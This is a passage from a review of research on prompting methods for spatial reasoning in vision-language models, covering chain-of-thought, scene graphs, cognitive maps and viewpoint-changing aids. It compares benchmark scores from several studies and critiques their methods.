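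Jin and colleagues divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered the picture (visual reflection, as in "Let me double-check the image") or questioned its argument (verbal reflection). Verbal reflection peaked around the middle of the chain, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start. In a separate analysis of reasoning models, attention (the internal weighting of earlier tokens) also shifted away from the image and towards the text already written.

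All of this evidence is correlational, and both trends have possible explanations other than the model neglecting the image. The instructions given to GPT-4.1 also count plain description, such as noting a red circle next to a box, as visual reflection, so a sensible chain that describes the picture first and calculates afterwards would show the same decline. Attention to the image would also tend to shrink as the chain grows, because there is more text to attend to. Jin and colleagues looked for these patterns in mathematics and logic problems, so the patterns may not carry over to spatial questions. A causal test would be to hide the picture from the model halfway through its reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

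They changed the pictures in one experiment, covering key details with a mosaic. The reasoning models then showed more reflection of both kinds, so they were responding to the image. But they still rarely declined to answer, much like the models Kancheti and colleagues tested on grey images.

Jin and colleagues' error analysis is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models stop looking at the image. In logic puzzles, they attributed more than 80% of CoT errors to visual reasoning, which they define as perceiving the picture correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. In one example, GPT-4o had to find the missing number in a hexagon with five others. Asked directly, it correctly answered 3. With CoT, it read all five numbers correctly, so looking at the hexagon again would not have helped. It then tried several patterns, calculated that the missing number was 6, which was not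 one of the options, and answered 8.

In a second test, Jin and colleagues had o4-mini break problems into smaller questions, some of which needed the picture and some only text. Models scored about 20% lower on the visual questions, and a model's score on those predicted its score on the full problems better than its score on the text questions did. This is further evidence that the models are weaker at reasoning about pictures, but it doesn't show whether longer chains of thought make them worse.

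The length of the chain may still matter. Kancheti and colleagues noticed that GPT-5-mini, which CoT neither helped nor harmed, wrote about 350 characters of reasoning, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600, with much second-guessing and repetition. They suggest that brevity protects the GPT models. This comparison is also correlational, and the 350 characters exclude GPT-5-mini's internal reasoning, so its full chain may not have been short.

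## Does listing objects and their relations first work better than plain reasoning?

Prompts that require a list of objects and their relations before the answer have usually beaten direct answers, sometimes by 20 points. Their lead over plain step-by-step reasoning is much smaller in the one study that ran both on the same questions, and the study with the biggest gains published no scores for plain reasoning. A list might help because an entry such as "bird, below, giraffe" makes clear which object is being located. Without that, a model can mix up the two objects. When asked where a bird was relative to a giraffe, Gemma-3-4b described the picture correctly but then gave the giraffe's position relative to the bird.

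### Two calls and a list

Scene-graph prompting uses the model twice. The first call contains the image, the question and an instruction to write a scene graph in JSON, a text format for structured data. For a photograph of the desk, and the question whether the mug is left or right of the lamp, the model might write:

```
{"objects": ["mug", "laptop", "lamp"],
 "attributes": {"laptop": "open", "lamp": "tall"},
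 "relations": [["mug", "left of", "laptop"],
               ["lamp", "right of", "laptop"]]}
```

In the second call, the model gets the image again, the question and this list, with an instruction to answer using the image and scene graph as context. Listing the relations made models worse on StepGame, but there the list replaced the story. Here the model still has the image, so it can in principle notice a mistake in its own list. But the list leaves the frame of reference ambiguous, because "left of" in the JSON could still mean the viewer's left or the laptop's.

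Mitra, Huang and colleagues introduced this method in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2024. They included the question in the first call because a list based on the image alone might contain many irrelevant objects. The models they tested are now obsolete, but they made a proper comparison with plain reasoning, using Kojima and colleagues' step-by-step method, which also takes two calls.

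One of their tests was Winoground, which has 400 pairs of photographs and captions. The two captions in a pair use nearly the same words but with objects or relations swapped, and many of the swaps aren't spatial. The table shows group scores in per cent, the same all-or-nothing measure RocketScience uses.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
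| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.3 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Sphinx | 16.3 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 33.5 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

The scene graph raised GPT-4V's score by 9.8 points, compared with 7.5 for plain reasoning. The 2.3-point difference amounts to nine pairs and could be due to chance. But across all four models and seven scores, the scene graph beat plain reasoning in 27 of 28 comparisons. The seven scores aren't independent, since three come from Winoground, but this consistency still suggests a small real advantage. For GPT-4V, the advantage was never more than 2.4 points.

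It is less clear that the advantage comes from the graph. When Mitra and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-13B write an ordinary caption instead, its average on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, fell only from 72.1% to 70.7%. On the benchmark's spatial-relation questions, the model scored 55.3% with the caption, 54.5% with the graph and 51.5% when answering directly. Asking for each object's coordinates as well didn't help.

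They also concluded that the method works best for larger models, because LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 66.3% without the graph and 66.1% with it. The 66.3% average can't be right, because all seven category scores behind it are 58.0% or lower. The small model improved with the graph in all seven categories, including from 33.8% to 42.8% on spatial relations.

### The 22-point gain on CV-Bench

The largest recent gains come from a New York University group, unconnected with the Ji and colleagues who tested map coordinates. In *Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ji, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used almost the same two calls with three open models. They tested them on CV-Bench, whose 2,638 questions cover counting, the relation between two objects in the image, which object is nearer the camera (depth), and which object is nearer a third one (distance). Each cell gives percentage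 accuracy with direct answers, then with the scene graph.

| Task | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PaliGemma 2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.4 → 67.6 | 50.8 → 64.2 | 64.0 → 36.8 |
| Relation | 55.1 → 74.9 | 63.2 → 73.7 | 77.1 → 62.1 |
| Depth | 74.0 → 89.2 | 66.3 → 66.2 | 51.8 → 63.0 |
| Distance | 31.3 → 73.5 | 64.7 → 69.0 | 14.8 → 52.5 |
| All questions | 53.76 → 75.66 | 60.54 → 68.08 | 52.16 → 53.57 |

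A later table in the same paper swaps two of the totals, giving Llama 68.08% and Qwen 75.66%. The task scores above add up to the totals shown here, so the later table is wrong.

Of Llama's 21.9-point gain, 9.6 points come from the distance questions, where its score with the direct prompt is suspiciously low. Those questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and 31% on 600 questions is too far below that to be bad luck. Either the model systematically chose the wrong object or the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers. In the second case, part of the gain would come from the scene-graph prompt's instruction to put the final answer between tags. Ji and colleagues don't print their direct prompt or count unreadable replies, so it's unclear which happened.

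PaliGemma 2's 14.8% on distance raises the same doubt. With the scene graph it rose to about the level of guessing, which alone added 8.6 points to the overall score. The other three tasks together lowered the overall score by about 7 points, because large losses on counting and relations outweighed the gain on depth. A version of PaliGemma 2 that the group had fine-tuned on spatial questions fell by even more, from 66.8% to 57.1%. A model with 3 billion parameters may write bad scene graphs and then rely on them.

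Kancheti and colleagues tested the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CV-Bench's depth and distance questions and got 83.8% with their base prompt and 76.1% with the CoT prompt. In the table above, Qwen averages 65.5% on those questions with direct answers and 67.6% with the scene graph, well below both of those scores. Differences in image handling or answer extraction may explain the gap, but the scene graph's gain over direct answers is poor evidence that the prompt helps, because the direct-answer baseline is so low.

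### The comparison that isn't in the tables

Ji and colleagues state that plain CoT prompting doesn't help with spatial questions and can do harm, whereas scene graphs help a great deal. Their tables have no row for plain CoT on CV-Bench. They attribute the finding to earlier work and their own preliminary experiments, without publishing scores. Kancheti and colleagues did find that Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with plain CoT, which supports the claim about plain CoT, but they used a different set-up.

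The scene-graph condition also includes plain reasoning, because the system prompt for both of its calls tells the model to "Think and then answer". Ji and colleagues noticed that the first call's output often already contained the right answer, so the second call mainly cleaned up the format. A gain over direct answers could therefore come from the reasoning, the scene graph or the reformatting. Separating these effects would require running the same two calls with a request for free-form reasoning in place of the JSON.

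Their experiment on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, comes close to that. The first call asked only for a description of every object's colour, shape, size, position and material. Qwen's score rose from 61.3% to 72.7% and Llama's from 68.5% to 70.7%. The prompt asked for no JSON or graph, yet Qwen gained more from it than from the scene graph on CV-Bench. The benchmarks differ, but the result fits the finding that captions helped LLaVA nearly as much as graphs did. Getting the model to describe the scene before it answers may matter more than the form of the description.

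Scene graphs also helped on two other benchmarks. On SAT, which includes questions about pairs of images in which the camera or an object has moved, Llama scored 69.4% with direct answers and 74.4% with a scene graph. It scored 70.4% when asked to record only whether each object had moved left, moved right or stayed put. On *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, a scene graph raised Llama's score from 68.8% to 78.1%. Qwen's score seems to have risen from 66.8% to 70.3%, but its row in the results table is missing a cell, so the scores could belong to different columns.

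### One call, and other variants that failed

Two calls take more computation than one, because the model has to process the image twice and write a list of objects and relations in between. But Ji and colleagues report, without giving scores, that accuracy dropped significantly when a single prompt asked for both the list and the answer. They attribute the drop to the model answering too quickly and producing the list only perfunctorily.

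Solved examples caused a similar problem. When each example contained a question, a scene graph and an answer in one block, the model copied the graphs almost word for word and changed only the answer. Leaving the answers out of the examples for the first call fixed this. The group used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to select the examples, so any gain from them is partly due to its help. The gain was small, as the first rows of this table of Llama 4 Scout's CV-Bench scores show.

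| Addition to the scene-graph prompt | All questions | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| Four examples, set out as a conversation | 77.7% | 75.2% |
| A confidence score for each entry | 74.4% | 71.8% |
| A depth map of the picture | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Reasoning written as a program | 51.6% | 36.9% |
| Relations written as symbols | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| A typed grid, redrawn at each step | 47.8% | 35.2% |
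| *Direct answer, no scene graph* | *53.8%* | *31.3%* |

The last three additions pushed Llama below its direct-answer score. The symbols and the grid are the Chain-of-Symbol and Visualization-of-Thought prompts, which had helped GPT models with scenes described in words. Ji and colleagues say these prompts don't suit tasks such as counting or judging depth, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the model fell to 34% on questions with two options when it scored 73.5% with the same scene graph and no symbols. The three distance scores are close to the suspicious direct-answer score, which again suggests that many answers were unreadable or reversed.

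The figures in these rows are also less reliable. A score of 36.91% on 600 distance questions would mean 221.5 correct answers, so the variants may have been run on a different sample from the main test.

Depth maps are images in which brightness shows how far away each point is. The maps, made by a separate program called DepthAnythingV2, gave the model information it didn't otherwise have. They barely changed accuracy on depth questions (89.2% to 89.4%) and slightly lowered it on distance, although the paper's text describes both as improvements. Accuracy fell by 16 points on relations and 21 on counting. The overall drop must also be larger than the printed total suggests, because the four task scores imply about 65% overall, not 71%. Llama evidently couldn't combine the depth map with the original image, and the map lowered accuracy on questions that had nothing to do with depth.

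### Writing the relation both ways round

Constraint-aware prompting produces both the list and the answer in a single call. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Spatial Relations through Constraint-Aware Prompting*, Wu, Liu and He (2025) built it on two operations from the formal calculi: converse, which reverses a relation, and composition, which chains two relations through a third object.

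The prompt has the model label the two objects in the question A and B and state their horizontal, vertical and depth relations in a fixed format. In the bidirectional version, the model states B's position relative to A, then A's position relative to B. In the transitivity version, it picks a third object, C, and relates both A and B to it before relating them to each other. Another version combines the two.

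They tested GPT-4o on 600 yes/no questions from each of three datasets of photographs, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. One baseline asked only for yes or no. A second had the model think step by step and state the relations in the fixed format, without any constraint. The third column below is calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong "yes" when the answer is "no" | Cost per 100 questions |
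|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 66.4% | 50% | $0.24 |
| Step by step, fixed format | 71.0% | 43% | $0.38 |
| Bidirectional | 77.8% | 36% | $0.56 |
| Transitivity | 75.6% | 28% | $0.63 |
| Combined | 80.1% | 31% | $0.77 |

The combined prompt scored 13.7 points higher than direct answers and 9 points higher than the step-by-step baseline. With 1,800 questions, gains this large are not due to chance. The gain over the step-by-step baseline ranged from 7 points on ARO and GQA to almost 13 on MMRel. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 65.6% with direct answers, 71.4% with the step-by-step baseline and 77.2% with the combined prompt. Small open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters gave unstable answers and sometimes failed to follow the format.

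The bidirectional version probably works because it states the reversed relation first, rather than because of the idea that inspired it, consistency between the two statements. If consistency mattered, writing both relations should help more than writing only the reversed one. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 77.9% with only the reversed relation and 77.8% when the direct relation followed it. It scored 75.4% with only the direct relation and 75.7% when the reversed relation followed it.

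GPT-4o tends to agree with the question, wrongly answering "yes" half the time when asked directly. Starting with the reversed relation may counter this tendency. If the question is whether there is a cat to the left of a rabbit, a model that begins "the cat is..." can finish by repeating the question's words, but one that begins with the rabbit has to reword the relation. Starting with the reversed relation barely changed scores on the "yes" questions and raised them on the "no" questions, which fits this explanation. The explanation is still a guess, and it would not carry over to questions that offer several relations to choose from.

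A difference of three-quarters of a point hardly matters here, but some of the ablations do, because they separate the effect of the list from the effect of the reasoning. The table gives average accuracy when the researchers dropped the phrase "think step by step" or replaced the fixed format with the same request in ordinary sentences.

| Prompt | Full version | No "think step by step" | No fixed format |
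|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 77.8% | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Transitivity | 75.6% | 71.3% | 70.3% |
| Combined | 80.1% | 73.7% | 78.1% |

The instruction to reason made no difference when the model only had to reverse a relation, which takes one simple step, but it added 4 to 6 points when the model had to combine relations through a third object. So the list supplies statements to reason from, and the reasoning helps only when those statements need combining. The fixed format mattered most for the bidirectional prompt, perhaps because GPT-4o follows an output template more strictly than a description of what to write.

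Adding a third object as a reference doesn't always help. In one failure, GPT-4o had to say where a cabinet was relative to a wall and chose a refrigerator as the reference. It correctly wrote that both were to the left of the refrigerator, but that doesn't show which of the two is further left. The reference is useful only if it lies between the other two objects or otherwise separates them, and the prompt let the model pick one at random. In another failure, the model misjudged where a building was from a horse's point of view. Writing the relation both ways can't fix that, because reversing a wrong relation gives another wrong one that is consistent with it.

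### How good are the lists, and do new models need them?

A list helps only as far as its entries are right. *EmbodimentSemantic*, a 2026 benchmark of scenes in which robots handle objects, compares model-written scene graphs with correct ones. The strongest model, a version of Gemini, used almost all the right kinds of relation (coverage of 0.968 out of 1), but its F1 score for complete entries was only 0.567. It often attached a sensible relation to the wrong pair of objects, or to the right pair in the wrong order. Gemma made a similar mistake with the bird and the giraffe, but here the mistake is in the list that was meant to prevent it.

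Errors in an object list tend to carry over into the answer. *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning* (Kocour, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted mistakes in otherwise perfect object lists for videos of rooms. Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the video and was warned that the list might be faulty, but its answers still lay in the direction of the planted mistake 66% of the time, compared with 22% without the list. *SpatialThinker* (2025) describes a model trained to write scene graphs, whose answers were about 16 points more accurate when the graph was correct. Part of that gap is probably because simple pictures make both the graph and the answer easier to get right.

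*Zero-Shot Vision Language Reasoning via Dual-layer Scene Graph Chain of Thoughts* (Bansal, Kapoor and Pandey, 2026) proposes having the model list objects and relations in two scene graphs: one of the whole scene and another, made in two steps, of what the question needs. The whole-scene graph is meant to keep context that a question-specific graph would drop. The paper reports substantial improvements on compositional tasks, but it is a two-page student abstract, and the method needs a fuller test. A second graph also adds computation, and a model that assigns relations to the wrong objects in one graph may well do so in both.

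Nobody seems to have repeated the two-call comparison, with plain reasoning as a control, on a leading 2026 model. The closest test is a side experiment by Kocour and colleagues. They showed GPT-6 Astra up to 106 frames of a video of a room and had it list the objects with their positions and sizes in metres, which produced about 120 objects per room. The model then answered 800 questions about distances, directions, sizes and the like, given its own list and 32 frames of the video. It did no better than with the frames alone, when it scored 65.0%. The score rose to 74.7% with a list that separate reconstruction software had measured from the video.

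GPT-6 Astra's own list contained only what it had already inferred from the frames, so the result fits the distinction between organising information and adding it. Listing only the objects' names did even worse. When the researchers removed the positions and sizes from the measured list, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.9%, compared with 68.6% with no list.

The experiment differs from scene-graph prompting in ways that could have affected the result. GPT-6 Astra wrote its list before it knew the question, so it couldn't focus on the two or three relevant objects, and the list contained estimated measurements rather than relations such as "left of". The questions also required judgements in metres across a whole room, which are harder to make by eye than judging whether a mug is left of a lamp. A list written for the question might still help a similar model with single photographs, unless the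 model already makes one in its reasoning.

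## Does having the model write out a map or change its viewpoint help?

Writing a cognitive map requires more of a model than listing relations, because the model has to choose a position for every object. Writing their own maps has helped some models and hurt others. Correct maps help strong models a great deal, and training a model to draw maps helps more than prompting it to. Changing the viewpoint has produced even larger gains, but in the most successful method, other programs take the measurements and rotate the viewpoint.

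### Answering from a grid

Suppose a model has seen a video of a living room and has to say whether the lamp, the television or the door is closest to the sofa. A map prompt tells it to treat the room as a 10-by-10 grid, estimate the centre of each object and write the positions in a fixed format:

```
{"sofa": [[2, 2]], "lamp": [[5, 6]],
 "television": [[8, 2]], "door": [[9, 9]]}
```

The lamp is 3 columns and 4 rows from the sofa, so it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 cells away. The television is 6 cells away and the door about 9.9, so the answer is the lamp.

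Small errors in the map can change the answer. If the model puts the lamp one cell too far in each direction, at (6, 7), the lamp's distance grows to 6.4 cells and the answer becomes the television. A correct map can also lead to the wrong answer, because it records centres, while a question may ask about the closest points. If the sofa is four cells long and stretches from (0, 2) to (4, 2), its near end is 4 cells from the television and 4.1 from the lamp, so the right answer is the television.

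Direction questions also require agreement on how the axes run. Someone at the sofa facing the television looks along row 2 towards higher column numbers, which we can call east. The lamp is on their left if row numbers increase to the north and on their right if they increase to the south. A mirror-image map therefore keeps every distance correct but swaps left and right.

### The 2024 result that made maps popular

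*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. Its eight tasks cover counts, distances, directions, sizes, routes and the order in which objects appear. A numerical answer's score is the share of ten tolerance levels it meets, from within 50% of the true value to within 5%, so an estimate that is 22% off scores 0.6.

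The study tested three verbal methods on Gemini 1.5 Pro, its best-performing model. The first added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The second took a majority vote over five such chains of thought. The third was a branching search in which the model drafted three plans, voted for one, wrote three answers from it and voted on those. The baseline prompt required only a number or letter, so the three methods were compared with strictly direct answers.

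Step-by-step reasoning and branching search each lowered the average score by about 4%, and the majority vote lowered it by 1.1%. The three methods improved scores for absolute distance and order of appearance, but lowered scores for object size and room size by 8% to 21%. One published example of the model's reasoning suggests why. The model estimated that a bathroom was two toilets wide and three toilets long, took a toilet to be 0.4 metres across, and calculated an area of about 1 square metre, which is too small for most bathrooms. Multiplying estimated lengths also compounds their errors. If each side is 20% too long, the area is 44% too large.

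For the map experiment, Yang and colleagues used only the relative-distance task, in which the model picks the object closest to a given one. These are Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores:

| Map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Its own, 10 by 10 | 56% |
| Its own, 20 by 20 | 54% |
| Correct, 10 by 10 | 66% |
| Correct, 20 by 20 | 78% |

The 10-point gain from the model's own map, now a standard argument for map prompts, probably amounts to five questions. The 46% baseline matches the model's score on a subset with 50 questions per task, and every score in the table is a multiple of 2%. With 50 questions, LLaVA-Video-72B's 6-point gain with a map would be three questions, and LLaVA-Video-7B's 8-point loss would be four. The benefit of a correct 20-by-20 map is too large to be due to chance. The finer grid probably helped because each cell of the coarser grid covers 50 centimetres in a room 5 metres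 across, and some benchmark questions have options that differ by little more than 15 centimetres.

The maps Gemini drew were much more accurate at short distances. Yang and colleagues counted a distance as correct if it was within one cell of the true distance. By that measure, 64% of the shortest distances were correct, 12% of those around 7 cells, and none of those beyond 9. They conclude that the model builds several local maps of a space rather than one global map. But the fixed tolerance exaggerates the decline. If a map shrinks the whole room by 25%, a distance of 2 cells becomes 1.5 and passes, while a distance of 8 becomes 6 and fails, even though the map still ranks all the distances correctly.

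### The same prompts on later models

*Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison on all of VSI-Bench with newer models. It also tests least-to-most prompting, which splits a question into easier ones, and TRACE, the paper's own method, which has the model write a richer text map. In TRACE, the model sets the axes from the room's layout, records the camera's path with times and compass headings, and lists each object separately with estimated coordinates in metres. The table gives average scores.

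| Prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 52.6 | 36.3 | 39.8 |
| Step by step | 53.7 | 29.8 | 37.5 |
| Branching search | 58.9 | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| Least-to-most | 59.5 | 38.0 | 38.3 |
| Cognitive map | 59.7 | 35.5 | 36.9 |
| TRACE | 60.2 | 39.4 | 41.4 |

The ordinary map raised the score of Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 reasoning model, by 7 points and slightly lowered the scores of the two open models. Even for Gemini, it was hardly better than branching search or least-to-most prompting, neither of which requires a map. On relative distance, the task from the 2024 experiment, the map added about 1 point each for Gemini and MiMo and lowered Qwen's score by 4.

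Gemini gained more on other tasks, improving by 13 points on counting, 9 on absolute distance and 8 on relative direction. Step-by-step reasoning alone gave the same 8 points on direction. The map also added 5 points on object size and 7 on room size, although a grid of object centres contains neither sizes nor a scale. Some of the benefit must therefore come from working through the scene before answering rather than from the layout.

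TRACE beat the ordinary map by 4 to 5 points with the open models but by only 0.4 points with Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance. On OST-Bench, whose questions follow someone exploring a scene, Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.2 with direct answers, 59.0 with a map and 60.4 with TRACE.

### Several photographs of one scene

Maps should help most when no single picture shows the whole scene. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindCube, a benchmark for this situation. Each question comes with a few photographs of one scene, taken as the camera turns on the spot, moves among the objects or circles them. A typical question asks what is behind the viewer at one of the camera positions.

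One study tested several changes to the prompt on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, without retraining it. On 1,050 questions, where guessing scores about 32%, the model got 37.8% right when it answered directly. Adding frames from between the given views made no difference. Letting the model reason freely before answering raised the score to 40.5%, and having it draw a map before reasoning raised it to 41.3%. The map added only nine correct answers over reasoning alone, which could easily be luck.

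The maps were also inaccurate. Only 7% of the plain maps, which gave object positions, had every pair of objects in the right relation. When the model also had to mark the cameras and which way things faced, the share fell to 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues then gave the model a correct map in place of the photographs. It scored 32.0%, no better than guessing, when it had to answer immediately, and 41.4% when it could first reason over the map in writing, so even then the map was of limited use.

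### Which models can use a correct map?

Stronger models benefit much more from a map. *Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put MindCube's correct maps into the prompts of seven models as text and compared their percentage accuracy with and without the map.

| Model | No map | Correct map | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 30.4 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.2 | 46.4 | +6.2 |
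| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.5 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.3 | 44.8 | +0.5 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 64.1 | 67.5 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 | 71.8 | +19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.7 | 81.3 | +30.6 |

The maps contain nearly all the information needed to answer the questions. When Qwen3.5-27B could load the same map into a physics engine and have the engine perform the turns, it scored 98.3%. The models that gained little evidently failed to work out what someone would see from a given square, facing a given way.

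Cao and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B draw its own map and answer by querying the engine about it. The model scored 41.3%, 11 points lower than with no map. Its score fell 23 points on questions where the camera turns on the spot and 13 points where the camera moves among the objects, but rose 2 points where the camera circles them. With the correct map, the same procedure was almost perfect, so the errors came from the drawing.

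*Theory of Space* (2026) reports an "externalization gap" between the layout that models seem to hold internally and the cruder map they write out. Telling a model to answer from its map may therefore discard information it would have used in a direct answer.

Even correct maps don't reliably help on video benchmarks. *ViSRA* (2026) gives models the true map along with the video for scenes in part of VSI-Bench, and finds little benefit on most task types. In one case, a model answered correctly from the video alone but wrongly once it also had the map. The small overall benefit conflicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's large gain on relative distance. The task probably explains part of the difference, since a map of positions shows which object is nearest but not how long a table is or what appeared first.

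Some scenes don't suit a top-down grid. *Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration for the CVPR 2026 VidLLMs Challenge* (2026) reports no consistent improvement from map prompts. The challenge videos cut abruptly between shots, so there was often no single space to draw, and many questions were about height, which a top-down map leaves out.

The system message in *AlloSpatial* (2026) warns the model that a map made by reconstruction software may omit objects or include "ghost" ones, and asks it to check the map against the images. A warning may not be enough, since Gemini 3.8 Flash still leaned towards planted mistakes after Kocour and colleagues warned it about them.

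### Training a model to draw the map

Wang and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter model with correct maps and 10,000 written reasoning chains, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows its percentage accuracy on the same 1,050 questions.

| What the model writes before its answer | No training | Trained on examples | Then reinforcement learning |
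|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.8 | 52.7 | not tested |
| Reasoning | 40.5 | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| A plain map | not tested | 54.3 | not tested |
| A plain map, then reasoning | 41.3 | 57.8 | 61.3 |

The paper's main reported gain is 20 points, from 37.8% to 57.8%. Training on questions and answers alone, with no maps or reasoning, accounts for 15 of those points. Reasoning added about 3 more, and drawing the map first added another 2.4. In the last column, both models started from the version that had already learned to draw maps, so the 59.1% for reasoning alone may include some benefit from map training.

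More accurate maps did not always lead to more accurate answers. The model that learned only to draw maps got every relation right in 46% of its maps, compared with 35% for the model that drew maps and reasoned, but the second model answered more questions correctly. Reinforcement learning then raised the second model's answer accuracy by 3.5 points, while its share of fully correct maps stayed at 35%.

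The training's gains came from questions in which the camera moves among the objects or around them. On questions where the camera turns on the spot, the final model scored 29.5%, which is below chance, while GPT-5 scored 93% without this training.

Newer training methods have gone well beyond 61%. In *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026) reach 80.5% with a model that updates its map after each new view. Short Python statements check the intermediate steps against the map, so training can reward each step as well as the final answer. The largest gain over earlier methods, 29.5 points, was on the turning questions. *OmniView-Space* (2026) describes training a model to draw the map from the viewpoint the question asks about, so the model doesn't have to rotate a map drawn from another viewpoint.

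These scores come from models trained for this kind of test. *ViSRA* reports that such training mostly improves results on the benchmark itself and carries over very little to other spatial questions.

### Redrawing the scene from another viewpoint

The hardest step in many of these questions is imagining the scene from somewhere other than the camera's position. *MetaSpace* (2026) reports that map prompting raised GPT-4o's score on direction questions of this kind to 0.45, which is still low, and that chain-of-thought helped less.

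*OmniSpatial* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested two aids on its benchmark of everyday scenes, driving questions and puzzles. Both rely on outside software, so they add information as well as organising it. One, PointGraph, uses a detection program to locate the objects and gives their positions in the prompt as a scene graph. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 1,500-question test set.

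| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48.9 | 51.5 | 41.5 |
| Step by step | 49.8 | 51.5 | 40.6 |
| PointGraph | 50.5 | 53.2 | 44.4 |

Gains of 2 to 3 points are close to what chance could produce on a test this size, though all three models improved.

The other aid, SpatialCoT, has a program generate six new views of the scene from a single photograph and shows them to the model as a collage. On perspective questions, it scored 2 points higher than step-by-step prompting for both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When a question required someone else's viewpoint, GPT-4.1-mini improved only from 40.1% to 42.4%, while people score 94.3%.

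A plainer picture has worked much better. Lee, Je and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation*, split the task so that the model never has to imagine the turn. For a question such as whether a dog is to a man's left or right, their method goes through these steps:

1. The model names the objects that matter, here the man and the dog.
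2. Separate programs estimate each object's position in three dimensions and the way it faces.
3. The model decides whose viewpoint the question asks about, and software recalculates all the positions with the man at the origin, looking straight ahead.
4. The model gets either the new coordinates as text or a simple drawing of the scene from the man's position, with a coloured cube for each object. With the drawing, the question changes too, so that "the dog" becomes "the red box".

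The last step is an ordinary left/right question from the viewer's own position, which models handle far better. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on simple rendered scenes, which extend the test from *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, and on photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50% throughout.

| Question | No aid | New coordinates | Coloured cubes |
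|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered: left or right | 43.3 | 88.7 | 89.7 |
| Rendered: which is closer | 74.3 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Rendered: visible or not | 51.3 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Rendered: which way it faces | 43.0 | 62.0 | 88.3 |
| Photographs: left or right | 35.0 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| Photographs: visible or not | 45.1 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
| Photographs: which way it faces | 53.5 | 61.0 | 66.5 |

The drawing worked as well as the coordinates on left/right questions and clearly better on visibility and facing questions, where the model often made simple logical errors with the coordinates. Without any aid, GPT-4o correctly answered only 2% of the left/right questions about photographs, most likely because it judged from the camera's viewpoint.

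Realistic new views did far worse than cubes. When Lee and colleagues used an image generator, ViewCrafter, to produce the scene from the other viewpoint, the model scored 28.4% on left/right questions about photographs, because the generated pictures contained noise and invented details. Cubes show almost nothing but position, which is all a left/right question needs.

The method depends on accurate measurements. Left/right accuracy was 17 points lower on photographs than on rendered scenes, where objects are easier to locate. The main comparison also doesn't test a model that is given the measured positions from the camera's viewpoint and has to convert them to the new viewpoint itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the measurements and how much from the conversion. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the conversion matters a great deal for weaker models. A correct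 map alone did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score, but the same map with an engine to do the conversion raised it from 41.5% to 84.2%.

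## Does adding marks or measurements to the input help?

Adding marks or measurements to the input often raises accuracy, but the whole gain can come from the software that produced them. Suppose a model answers 60% of left/right questions correctly on its own and a detection program gets 85% right. The model would gain 25 percentage points by copying the program's findings from the prompt, without any spatial reasoning.

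We learn more about a model from an improvement when the added information doesn't include the answer. Coordinates printed in the squares of a maze don't show the way out, so a model that does better with them could probably already plan a route but had trouble reading the maze.

### Cues from vision software

Akasaka and Han (2026), in *When More Is Less*, added cues to the prompts of three small VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and BLIP-3-5B. Four vision programs found the objects, outlined them, and estimated their depth and the direction they faced. Akasaka and Han turned this output into nine kinds of cue. Three gave box coordinates, depth and facing angle as raw numbers. The other six described a relation or property in words, such as left or right, above or below, and close or far. The questions came from *Visual Spatial Reasoning* and from EmbSpatial, a benchmark of cluttered scenes.

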